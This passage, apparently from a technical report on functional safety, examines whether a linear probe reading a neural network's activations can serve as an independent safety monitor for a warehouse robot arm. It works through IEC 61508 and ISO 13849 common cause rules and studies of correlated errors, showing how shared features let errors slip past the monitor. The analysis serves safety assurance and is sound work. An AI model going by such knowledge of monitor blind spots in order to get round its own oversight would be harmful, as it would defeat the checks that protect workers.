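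Training a new probe for each version would restore the match between probe and model, but its detection rate would have to be tested again. The retrained model will have lost some of its old errors and gained new ones, and the 299 errors from the last test provide little evidence of whether the probe can detect the new ones. The share of errors the probe catches changes even if the engineers retrain only the layers after the read-out layer, because the probe gives the same scores as before while the model's errors change.

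Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software. To be confident that a repair did no harm, developers have to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. A manufacturer who retrained the model every month and wanted 3 million failure-free hours for each version would need about 4,100 arms running day and night.

Even if the model is left unchanged, the evidence will eventually go out of date, because the warehouse will also get new packaging, shelves and staff, and the test data will gradually stop resembling what the camera sees. TR 5469 calls this drift and recommends planning how to handle updates from the earliest stages of design. For the arm, the plan would have to include a new set of dangerous errors for every new version of the model.

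## How do the standards define and score independence?

A monitor can work perfectly in tests and still fail at the same moment as the part it monitors. For example, an overheated cabinet could disable both the warehouse arm's computer and the controller that checks it. Engineers say that such parts must be "independent", but the standards make four different demands under that word:

- Redundant channels must be unlikely to fail together from a single cause.
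- Faults in the ordinary controls must not disable a safety function.
- Programs that share a computer must not corrupt each other's data or delay each other.
- Two channels on one chip must meet extra rules, because they share a piece of silicon.

A design can meet one independence requirement and fail another. Two programs with separate memory will both stop if the processor they share fails, and two separate computers running the same program will have the same programming errors.

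### The beta factor

A second channel lowers the PFH because it can still stop the machine after the other has failed, but a common cause failure (CCF) disables both. *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) traces the most common model of CCFs to the nuclear industry in 1974. The model needs only one extra number, beta (β), which is the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. With a β of 2%, two out of every 100 failures affect both.

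IEC 61508-6 gives a PFH formula for two channels of which either one is enough to stop the machine. Without diagnostics, and ignoring the few hours a repair takes, it becomes

PFH = 2 × [(1 − β) × λDU]² × T/2 + β × λDU

T is the time between proof tests, the thorough manual tests that find any remaining faults. The last term is the rate at which a single cause disables both channels. The rest of the formula covers two unrelated failures. It includes a factor of 2 because either channel can fail first. That first fault goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average, and the other channel has to fail within that time for both to be down.

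Suppose each channel has a λDU of 10⁻⁶ per hour and technicians test both once a year, or every 8,760 hours. With a β of 2%, unrelated failures contribute 2 × (0.98 × 10⁻⁶)² × 4,380 = 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ and common causes contribute 0.02 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the PFH is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. Other values of β give these results:

| β | Unrelated failures | Common causes | PFH | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
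| 0% | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 114 times |
| 2% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 times |
| 10% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 times |
| 50% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 times |

Even when β is 2%, common causes account for 70% of the PFH. When β is 50%, the PFH is about 18 times higher, and the second channel only halves the failure rate. Monthly tests would cut the PFH by 27% if β is 2%, but by only 0.4% if β is 50%, because a test can't catch the first failure before the second if both happen at once.

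A PFH of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ is in the PL e band, but this pair of channels wouldn't qualify for PL e because, without diagnostics, it doesn't even meet Category 3. If half of its failures are safe, its safe failure fraction is 50%, and IEC 61508-2 limits a pair of complex parts with that fraction to SIL 1.

Common causes also dominate in the process-plant example from The 61508 Association. Its two shutdown valves, either of which can close the line, have a β of 10%. The probability that both fail to close when needed is 1.05 × 10⁻³, and by the formula, common causes account for about 90% of that. The valves contribute about four fifths of the whole safety function's failure probability, so a better estimate of their β would matter more than almost any other improvement to the calculation.

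### How engineers estimate beta

Few companies have seen enough double failures to measure β, so Annex D of IEC 61508-6 estimates it with a checklist. According to Govardhan Rao, the checklist has 37 questions on eight kinds of defence against common causes. The answers add up to a score, which gives β for two channels:

| Score | β for logic | β for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
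| 70 to below 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to below 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

Some defences score more points if automatic tests run often. Rising temperature, for instance, rarely disables two channels at the same moment, so a frequent test may detect the first failure while the second channel still works. The annex therefore gives a separate value, βD, for failures that the tests detect.

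Systems with more than two channels need a correction to β. If any two of three channels must work, designers multiply β by 1.5. The 61508 Association applied this correction to three pressure transmitters, raising β from 10% to 15%, and the risk reduction factor of the whole plant function fell from 777 to 717. The Association also observes that engineers typically use the most conservative β without a proper evaluation.

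Govardhan Rao criticises the method for depending on the technology of its time, and argues that it needs new defences for technologies such as artificial intelligence. The method's estimates are often too high, which can lead companies to add unnecessary safety measures. Historical railway data also pointed to operation as the main source of common cause failures, whereas the checklist concentrates on design. For the warehouse arm, a cleaning crew that smears both cameras with the same cloth would therefore be as relevant as the wiring.

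The checklist can also underestimate β. It never gives more than 10% for two channels, however much they have in common, so it could not produce the 50% in the example. A designer whose channels share a sensor or processor should therefore treat the shared part as a single element in series, instead of relying on β to account for it.

### The ISO 13849-1 checklist

ISO 13849-1 has a shorter checklist in its Annex F. A design needs at least 65 of 100 points:

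| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Physical separation between the signal paths | 15 |
| Diversity, meaning different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
| Protection against excess voltage, pressure, current and temperature | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| An analysis of possible failures, with its results used in the design | 5 |
| Designers with training in the causes and effects of common cause failures | 5 |
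| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Protection against other environmental influences, such as heat, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |

Each measure earns full points or none. The points are those of the 2015 edition. DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview of the changes in the current edition, reports shorter wording in the table and fuller explanations in a new clause F.3, but no change to the points.

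Designers usually score each subsystem separately, because a measure that protects a pair of cameras may not protect a pair of contactors. DGUV notes that protection can also come from outside a component, such as from a filter or a shielded enclosure. Designers should document the assessment, which should cover foreseeable faults and misuse as well as normal operation.

The result is pass or fail. The standard's simplified method assumes a β of 2% whether a design scores 65 points or 100. The Markov models in ISO's 2026 technical report take the common cause factor as an input.

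Diversity isn't compulsory. Two identical computers running identical software can score up to 80 points. If their cables also ran side by side, they could still pass with exactly 65, if every other measure were in place. Without protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference, though, they would fail even with separate cables, because they could score at most 55.

Preventing contamination earns so many points because contamination can reach every channel. Hauke and colleagues warn that paper dust in the hydraulic oil of a paper-cutting guillotine can endanger its safe operation. Two valves that share the oil would both be exposed, so designers have to filter the oil and keep dust out of the system.

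### Shared design errors

IEC describes Annex D of IEC 61508-6 as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures". The method doesn't estimate how often two channels make the same software mistake.

Suppose the arm had two computers, each running a copy of the same network, and either could stop the arm. Engineers might reasonably estimate a β of 2% for the hardware. But if the network doesn't recognise a crouching worker in a dark jacket, both copies will miss the worker when they receive the same image. The second computer doesn't protect against that mistake, and the PFH of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ doesn't measure how often it happens.

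The draft third edition of IEC 61508-2 says in its introduction (reproduced by iTeh Standards) that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Designers may still claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate if they meet all the standard's requirements, including those for specifying, developing and testing it.

Diversity gives further protection. Hauke and colleagues describe a guillotine with two logic channels, one a microcontroller and the other a custom chip. The channels run different tests, and either can bring the machine to a safe state on its own. Using two technologies also helps against environmental disturbances that affect them differently.

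ISO 13849-1 sets easier software requirements for systems with diverse channels. According to DGUV, software in two diverse channels of a Category 3 or 4 system may follow the requirements for one performance level (PL) lower than the function needs. Hauke and colleagues explain that if the channels of a PL e system run the same embedded software, the developers have to meet the SIL 3 requirements of IEC 61508-3 instead.

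How the channels must differ depends on the error they need to guard against. Two computers from different manufacturers protect against a design flaw in one maker's processor, but not against a mistake in the neural network that both run. Even two networks with different designs could both miss a crouching person if their developers trained them on the same recordings, in which nobody crouched.

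### Separating safety functions from ordinary control

The ordinary controls move the arm using software that may change every month, and a fault in them must not prevent a protective stop. When a system combines ordinary and safety functions, clause 7.4.2.3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-2 treats all of it as safety-related unless the designers can show that failures of the ordinary functions don't cause dangerous failures of the safety functions. Rausand similarly states that in a system with several safety functions, the highest SIL applies to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent.

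The standard allows some dependence, provided the probability of a dependent failure is low compared with what the SIL requires. Rausand gives a stricter definition for layers of protection in process plants, where two layers are independent only if there is no potential for a common cause failure between them. Almost no two devices in the same building would meet this definition if it were applied literally.

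Whether the two circuits can share a part depends on what happens when that part goes wrong. Suppose the arm's ordinary controls and its stop circuit use the same power supply, and its brakes engage when the power fails. A power cut then stops the arm, which is a safe failure. Hauke and colleagues recommend this principle because a broken wire also can't produce a signal to move. But a voltage surge could destroy the stop circuit while leaving the drives able to move, so the designers would need surge protection or separate supplies.

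A shared sensor can cause subtler problems, even when both devices that use it are working correctly. If the model can change the camera's exposure to read a label, it may leave the image too dark for a safety function that uses the same camera to detect people. The designers could lock the exposure, or let only the safety function change it, but they would still have to show that no other command from the model can affect the image.

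Separation doesn't require redundancy. A single stop circuit can be completely separate from the ordinary controls and still have no backup when it fails.

### Programs that share a computer

Independence is easier to show when programs run on separate computers, but manufacturers often want to run everything on one to save money. IEC 61508-3 then treats all the software as safety-related, at the highest SIL of any function it performs, unless the developers can show that the programs don't interfere with each other. Annex F of the 2010 edition describes ways to prevent interference, but the annex is informative, so developers may use other methods.

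Interference through memory happens when one program changes another's data. Suppose a fault in the arm's model overwrites the distance at which a stop program must react, changing it from 1 metre to 1 centimetre. The stop program would keep running but would react too late to protect anyone. Processors can prevent this by giving each program its own region of memory and blocking other programs from writing to it. Without such hardware, developers have to rely on careful design and analysis of the code.

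One program can interfere with another's timing by taking too much processor time or holding a resource the other needs. If a burst of work by the model delayed the stop program by 0.2 seconds, the arm would take 0.7 seconds to stop instead of 0.5. A fixed schedule can reserve time for each program, and a time limit can end any program that runs too long. Strict priorities also help, but a high-priority program can still have to wait for a resource that a low-priority program holds, so the operating system has to prevent this.

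Even if memory and timing are perfectly protected, the model could still send a wrong value through a permitted connection. Hauke and colleagues therefore advise developers to check that a signal with a lower PL, for instance from an ordinary controller, can't override one with a higher PL. For PL d and e, developers should also trace the flow of data and control through the code, preferably with software tools.

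The software part is under revision too, and IEC (2025) has circulated a draft of its third edition, so the clause numbers may change.

### Two channels on one chip

A processor with two cores may look like two channels, but the cores share a piece of silicon and often a clock and a power supply. Heat from a short circuit in one can reach the other within moments. Annex E of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-2 sets conditions for digital chips whose makers claim that such duplication tolerates a fault:

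- Each channel, and each monitoring element such as a watchdog, needs its own physical block on the chip.
- Each channel needs its own inputs and outputs, which may not pass through the other channel.
- Each channel needs a diagnostic coverage of at least 60%.
- A short circuit or crosstalk between neighbouring blocks must not disable the safety function.
- The chip can't support a claim above SIL 3.

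The annex also has its own estimate of β, which starts at 33%, adds percentage points for features that connect the channels and subtracts them for features that separate them, such as separate power pins. The result may not exceed 25%. At that limit, the two channels in the worked example would have a PFH of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, nine times higher than at 2%, so putting both on one chip saves space and money but loses much of the benefit of redundancy.

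The reference to Annex E will soon be misleading, because the third edition moves the rules for semiconductors to a new part, IEC 61508-2-1, and Annex E of IEC 61508-2 becomes requirements for analysing common cause failures. Voting on this part closed on 13 November 2026, the same day as for IEC 61508-1, according to Genorma. The guidance in IEC 61508-6 remains informative in the draft by IEC (2025).

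### Which rules apply to a diagnostic?

Because a diagnostic only detects faults and starts a reaction, some of the rules apply to it differently than to a redundant channel:

| Rule | Redundant channel | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| β in the PFH formula | Yes | No, the formula includes only its diagnostic coverage |
| 65-point checklist | Yes, in Categories 3 and 4 | In Category 2, between the channel and its test equipment |
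| Separation from ordinary control | Yes | Yes, if the manufacturer claims credit for it |
| Non-interference in memory and timing | If it shares a computer with other software | If it shares a computer with other software |
| Rules for redundancy on one chip | If both channels are on the same chip | Only as a monitoring element on a chip with redundant channels |

Shared causes can make a diagnostic less effective even though its calculation doesn't include β. Suppose a channel has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and its test equipment detects 90% of those failures. If one failure in ten also disables the test equipment, for example because both use the same clock, coverage falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The rate of undetected dangerous failures nearly doubles, from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers have to look for shared causes when they analyse the channel's failures, and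 count any failure that also disables the test as undetected.

A diagnostic on the same chip as a single channel doesn't make the chip redundant, because diagnostics don't count toward fault tolerance under IEC 61508-2. The chip's maker can avoid the special rules for on-chip redundancy, but then can't claim that the chip tolerates a fault.

The third edition of IEC 61508-2 adds clause 7.4.12, on diagnostic functions. The consultancy Gofore (2025) thinks the new edition's clarifications may end the arguments about "diagnostics of diagnostics" that often come up when outside assessors examine a product.

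## Is a probe independent of the model it reads?

A probe with its own controller and power supply could meet many of the hardware requirements for independence, but its only input would still come from the model. If the model's early layers encode a crouching worker as a box, the model may swing a robot arm into the worker, and the probe will probably raise no alarm.

### What the model and the probe share

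| What they share | An error that defeats both | Can separation remove the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low sun washes out a worker's image | Not while the probe reads this model |
| Processor and memory | A faulty processor miscalculates the early layers | Partly, with a separate controller for the probe |
| Learned features | The network encodes a crouching worker as a box | No |
| Training data | Nobody crouches in any recording | Partly, with separate recordings for the probe |
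| Model updates | Retraining creates new errors and changes the activations | No, but the manufacturer can hold back an update until the probe passes a new test |

The probe can't simply have its own camera, because a second network would have to turn the new images into activations, and the probe would then be monitoring that network instead. Time stamps can reveal a frozen picture, but not one spoiled by low sun, because the camera is then still working as designed.

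Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an accident of this kind involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008. The cause was a poor algorithm for removing spikes from readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, and this software had no diverse backup. They warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. The early layers of the warehouse arm's network could be a single point of failure in the same way.

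Separating the hardware is easier, because a linear probe needs very little computing power and can run on a separate controller. If the main computer crashes, activations stop arriving and the controller can halt the arm. The controller should also check time stamps, in case the computer keeps sending the same activations. These checks don't help if the computer keeps running but miscalculates the model's early layers, because the controller still receives new vectors in the right format, but with the wrong numbers.

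Separate training data can also help. If the probe's builders stage their own training episodes with crouching workers, the probe may learn to recognise them, provided the network's activations for a crouching worker differ from those for a box. The test episodes also need to include crouching workers.

The probe's miss rate also depends on how the model is updated. Training can weaken the signal the probe relies on, and developers will naturally use the probe's alarms to find errors to fix. Suppose a model makes 1,000 dangerous errors in a long test and the probe catches 575 of them. The developers retrain the model, which eliminates 90% of the errors that raised an alarm but none of the others. About 58 detected errors and 425 undetected ones remain, so the miss rate has risen from 42.5% to 88%. The model makes fewer errors overall, but the undetected ones are just as frequent as before.

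### When a person is missing from the features

The limit on what a probe can detect follows from its formula. Let x be an image of an aisle with a crouching worker and x′ an image of the same aisle with a box in the worker's place. If the network produces the same activations for both, **h**(x) = **h**(x′), then

s(x) = **w** · **h**(x) + b = **w** · **h**(x′) + b = s(x′)

If the model's activations are identical for a worker and a box, the probe gives both the same score, so it can raise an alarm for the worker only if it also raises one for the box. A larger probe has the same problem because it reads the same activations.

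Exact equality would be unusual in a layer with thousands of activations. More likely, the worker changes them slightly. With the weights from the earlier example, (0.8, 0.4, −1), a change of (0.05, 0, −0.05) raises the score by 0.09. If ordinary changes in lighting move the score up and down by 1, no threshold could separate the worker from the box. Doubling all the weights would not help, because it would double both effects. The probe needs a combination of activations that responds more strongly to workers than to lighting, and the network may not have one.

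Many errors occur even when the network has the information it needs. The network may represent the worker clearly, but the layers that plan the movement may still send the arm through the space where the worker is crouching. A probe has a good chance of detecting this kind of error because the activations represent both the worker and the start of a bad plan.

The choice of read-out layer is therefore a compromise. An early layer retains more of the image but contains little about what the arm will do. A late layer contains more about the movement, but the network may already have discarded information about the worker as irrelevant to picking up the blue box. Reading several layers would help, though they all depend on the same image and the same first layer.

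### Memory tests also read the memory

A manufacturer could reply that every diagnostic has to observe the part it tests. A memory test reads the memory, and a checksum reads the stored weights. No assessor would reject a memory test for depending on the memory. Category 2 also explicitly allows the parts that collect signals to be inside the channel. A monitor with no connection to the model couldn't detect a bad plan before the arm began to move.

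This reply is correct but incomplete. Access to the activations doesn't break any of the independence rules, and an assessor who rejected a probe for that reason alone would also have to reject most ordinary diagnostics.

But unlike a probe, a memory test has a correct answer that comes from outside the part under test, so a fault in that part cannot change it. The test program writes a known pattern, such as 10101010, and reads it back. If the last bit is stuck at 1, the memory returns 10101011 and the comparison fails. A checksum works in a similar way, since the developers calculate the expected value before they install the weights.

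Nobody knows in advance what the activations should be for the scene in front of the camera, so the probe can only compare the actual activations with what it learned in training. Wrong activations can still look normal. A plausibility check on a temperature sensor has the same weakness. It detects the fault if the sensor reports 900 °C in a warehouse, but not if the sensor is stuck at 20 °C. To detect a stuck sensor, engineers usually add a second one.

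The manufacturer could program the computer to feed the network a stored image of a worker in the arm's path once a minute and check that the probe raises an alarm. This would take up one of every 600 scores and, much like a memory test, would detect many faults in the processor, the weights and the probe itself. It wouldn't show whether the network can recognise a worker who looks different from those in the stored images, such as one crouching in an unfamiliar jacket.

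### How much difference do shared errors make?

Suppose the model makes a dangerous error 10⁻³ times an hour, or once every 1,000 hours, and the manufacturer believes the probe misses 5% of these errors. The rate of undetected errors would be

0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one every 20,000 hours. Now suppose that half of the errors come from corrupted features, and that the probe misses 80% of those but still only 5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is

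0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 80% = 42.5%

The rate of undetected errors rises to 4.25 × 10⁻⁴ per hour (about one every 2,350 hours), which is 8.5 times the manufacturer's estimate.

Both results are far above the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Meeting that limit would require a miss rate below 0.1%. Even if the probe caught all errors from other causes, it would meet the limit only if fewer than one error in 800 came from corrupted features.

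The manufacturer could arrive at the wrong 5% by testing the model and the probe separately. For instance, a team might test a probe that reports people within reach on 20,000 scenes in which somebody is close to the arm. The results could look like this:

| | Model acts safely | Model makes a dangerous error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reports the person | 18,885 | 115 | 19,000 |
| Probe overlooks the person | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |
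| Total | 19,800 | 200 | 20,000 |

The model fails in 1% of the scenes and the probe in 5%. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%, or 10 scenes in which both fail, but the table shows 85. Multiplication is valid only if the probe is no worse in the scenes where the model fails. The probe fails in 85 of those 200 scenes, or 42.5%, compared with 5% overall.

If the probe's miss rate is measured on the model's real errors, we don't need to assume that the probe and the model fail independently. Multiplying the model's error rate by the share of those errors that the probe misses gives the rate of undetected errors by definition. The 42.5% figure already includes the effect of anything the model and the probe have in common. The tests on robot arms measured detection on the robots' own failures, so their miss rates also include this dependence, at least for the mixture of failures in each test.

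The overlap can also be expressed as a correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the probability that two checkers fail on the same case:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure probabilities, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. A ρ of zero means they are unrelated. If the model fails in 1% of scenes and the probe in 5%, the miss rate depends on ρ as follows:

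| ρ | Share of the model's errors that the probe also misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.17 | 42% |
| 0.44, the maximum for these failure probabilities | 100% |

A correlation of 0.17, which people in many fields would call weak, accounts for the whole difference between 5% and 42% here. The effect is this large because the model's errors are rare, so a small excess of shared failures makes up a large part of those errors.

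### Experiments with separately written programs

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before anyone used a probe on a robot. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and the majority result is used. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this method. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

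The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in 1,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one program from Irvine failed on all of them too. Independent failures of these two programs would have coincided less than once on average.

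The students worked independently but found the same parts of the problem difficult. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that errors unique to one program may be easier to find in testing, which leaves the shared ones. Using a probe's alarms to guide retraining would similarly tend to leave the failures the probe misses.

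Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one problem and from programs of at most 1,004 lines, written mostly by programmers with little professional experience. Using several versions can still improve reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three versions with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

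Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate teams don't produce independent failures. They define a function θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Littlewood and colleagues call it the difficulty of the input. Two separately developed versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

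P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose workers are standing in 95% of scenes, where a person detector misses them 0.1% of the time, and crouching in the other 5%, where it misses them 20% of the time. Its average failure probability is 1.1%. Two independent detectors with this average would both fail in about 0.012% of scenes, but two detectors that both have these failure rates for standing and crouching workers would both fail in 0.2%, nearly 17 times as often. If one detector has failed, the worker is probably crouching, so the other detector's chance of failing rises from 1.1% to 18%.

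Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance can be negative, so two versions can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, a camera system might have trouble with crouching workers and a laser scanner with dust. If each misses people 20% of the time in its own difficult 5% of scenes and 0.1% of the time in all others, and nobody ever crouches in dust, both fail in only 0.002% of scenes, about a sixth of the figure for independent failures. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the dependence between two versions rather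 than assume independence.

A probe fits these reliability models only loosely. Eckhardt and Lee assume that two versions fail independently once the input is fixed, but a probe doesn't meet even that condition, because it reads activations the model has just computed. However, its builders train it on the model's failures, a strong form of deliberate difference that could make the probe most sensitive where the model is weakest. It can detect only errors that leave some trace in the activations.

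Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which multiplication is justified. One channel is complex and fails with probability p_A. The other is so simple that its developers can plausibly claim it has no faults, and p_B is the probability that they are wrong. The probability that both channels fail is then at most p_A × p_B. If the simple channel is perfect, it works however difficult the scene is. If it isn't, Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that it fails every time the complex one does. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 1%, the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁵.

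The Sizewell B reactor, for example, has a primary protection system that runs about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary system. A linear probe is also simple, but it missed 20 of 200 errors in its test, so we already know it isn't perfect. The probability that the probe is imperfect, p_B, is therefore 1, and no further evidence can lower it. Multiplying the model's probability of failure by p_B then gives the same figure as for the model alone.

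Testing also could not prove that a probe and its model fail independently at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli reached that conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To measure how often two programs fail together, engineers have to observe joint failures, which are rarer than failures of either program alone.

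### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI has made code so cheap to produce that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI models fail together by comparing the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected from guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies, which suggests that better models won't necessarily be more diverse.

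In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

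Gorbett and colleagues come closest to the question about probes. They had 15 language models judge whether claims were true, and compared the models' yes-or-no answers with linear probes on the same models' activations. For pairs of different models, they counted how often both accepted the same false claim, after adjusting the answers so that the models said yes as often as the probes did:

| | Both accept the false claim | Correlation between errors |
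|---|---|---|
| Answers | 13.3% | 0.25 |
| Probes | 9.1% | 0.28 |

The probes made fewer joint errors because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. When the better probe was wrong, a second probe disagreed with it only about 40% of the time. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

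Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find claims that both probes had wrongly accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones. A further monitor for shared errors would therefore be less reliable in unfamiliar scenes, like the monitors it was meant to check.

All of these experiments used language models, and none compared a probe's errors with those of the model it reads. The correlation could be higher than 0.28, because a probe shares more with its own model than with another model. It could also be lower, because a probe that predicts robot failures has a different task from its model, whereas Gorbett's probes all classified the same claims. A manufacturer therefore can't use a correlation from these studies for its own probe. But the studies undermine the idea that a probe's errors are independent simply because it reads activations instead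 of outputs.

### What TR 5469 expects of an AI monitor

Clause 10.2.2 of TR 5469, in the edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, allows developers to build a monitor with or without AI. If they use AI, they have to consider how independent the monitor is of the main system when they justify the design. The clause sets no minimum level of independence and has no scoring method like the 65-point checklist for common causes.

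This clause doesn't exclude monitors that are closely tied to the model. It mentions neuron activations as a possible source of information, and one of its examples is a simpler network trained on the main model's outputs. It also warns that classifiers often fail silently, with a confident wrong answer. Developers should consider which faults a monitor detects and how those faults appear while the system runs. For the arm, the activations may reveal a bad plan, but they may not reveal a worker whom the network has encoded as a box.

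Clause 10.2.4 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, and lists ways in which two AI systems with the same task can differ. The arm's probe has a different task from its model, but the list is still a useful test:

| Difference | Does the arm's probe have it? |
|---|---|
| Development team | Possible |
| Labelling rules | Yes, its labels record intrusions into a person's space |
| Problem formulation | Yes, it predicts danger, whereas the model chooses movements |
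| Training data | Partly, since it learns from activations that the model's training data shaped |
| Hardware | Partly, since the model's computer calculates its input |
| Sensing | No |
| Self-check methods | Possible |
| AI technology | Partly, since a simple classifier sits on top of the shared network |

A second network with its own kind of sensor could differ in all eight ways, but that wouldn't guarantee independent errors. The same clause describes N-version programming for neural networks as training several models independently so that they are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. Given Knight and Leveson's results and the recent studies of language models, developers would have to demonstrate that independent training has this effect.

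Clause 9.6, on explainable AI, limits what a manufacturer can conclude when the probe raises no alarm. An explanation drawn from a network's middle layers is not enough to justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it. For example, the probe's builders might show that one combination of activations in a middle layer reliably indicates "person within reach", but if later layers don't use that information, the model could still move the arm towards the person.

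A fault in the model's later layers doesn't affect a detector that stops the arm whenever someone is within reach, because the detector's signal bypasses those layers. But a low score from a diagnostic isn't evidence that the later layers are working properly.

For redundant networks, clause 10.2.4 also mentions an analytical argument that the networks have no common cause failures, which developers would support with verification, validation and simulation. The arm's builders could use a simulator to vary clothing, posture and lighting, and record every scene in which the model errs and the probe raises no alarm. They could then report how often the two fail together, but they couldn't argue that common causes are absent, because low sun in the camera is enough to make both fail.

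## Can a learned probe meet the software requirements?

The warehouse arm's probe would need more than a low miss rate to pass a safety assessment, because it is also software. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, sets requirements for how developers specify, write, test and change a program. The probe's code could easily meet these requirements. They are much harder to apply to the probe's weights and the network that feeds it, because the standard's methods are meant for programs that people wrote and can explain line by line.

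### How IEC 61508-3 controls systematic failures

Software doesn't wear out, so the standard concentrates on keeping errors out during development and finding the ones that get in. IEC (2010) describes the current edition as a set of requirements for each phase of the software's life, including the tools that developers use. For the arm's stop program, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. The developers specify what the software must do, for example "request a stop within 0.05 seconds whenever the score reaches the threshold".
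2. They divide the program into modules and write the code under rules that exclude error-prone constructions.
3. They test each module, then the whole program on its hardware, and finally the complete system against the specification.
4. They trace every requirement forward to the code and tests that cover it, and trace the software back to the requirements it serves.
5. If anyone changes the program later, they analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests.

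Tables in the annexes list techniques for each phase and rate them for each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. For example, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) notes that the standard highly recommends formal methods for high SILs. These methods can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Developers may leave out a highly recommended technique or use one rated "not recommended", but they have to justify this and agree it with the assessor.

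The standard grades the result as a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade indicates how confident an assessor can be that an element's protection against systematic failures is good enough for the SIL with the same number, provided that users follow the element's safety manual. The arm's protective stop needs SIL 2, so its software needs SC 2. The element with the lowest grade limits the whole signal chain, so an SC 3 stop program that depends on an SC 1 program gives a function with SC 1. Systematic capability isn't a failure rate like PFH, which engineers add up along the chain.

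The one exception IEC 61508-2 allows is that two SC 1 elements can together count as SC 2 if a dangerous failure requires a fault in both and the elements are sufficiently independent. A manufacturer could try to combine the model and the probe this way, but a single error in the model's features can make both fail.

### What does Table A.2 say about AI?

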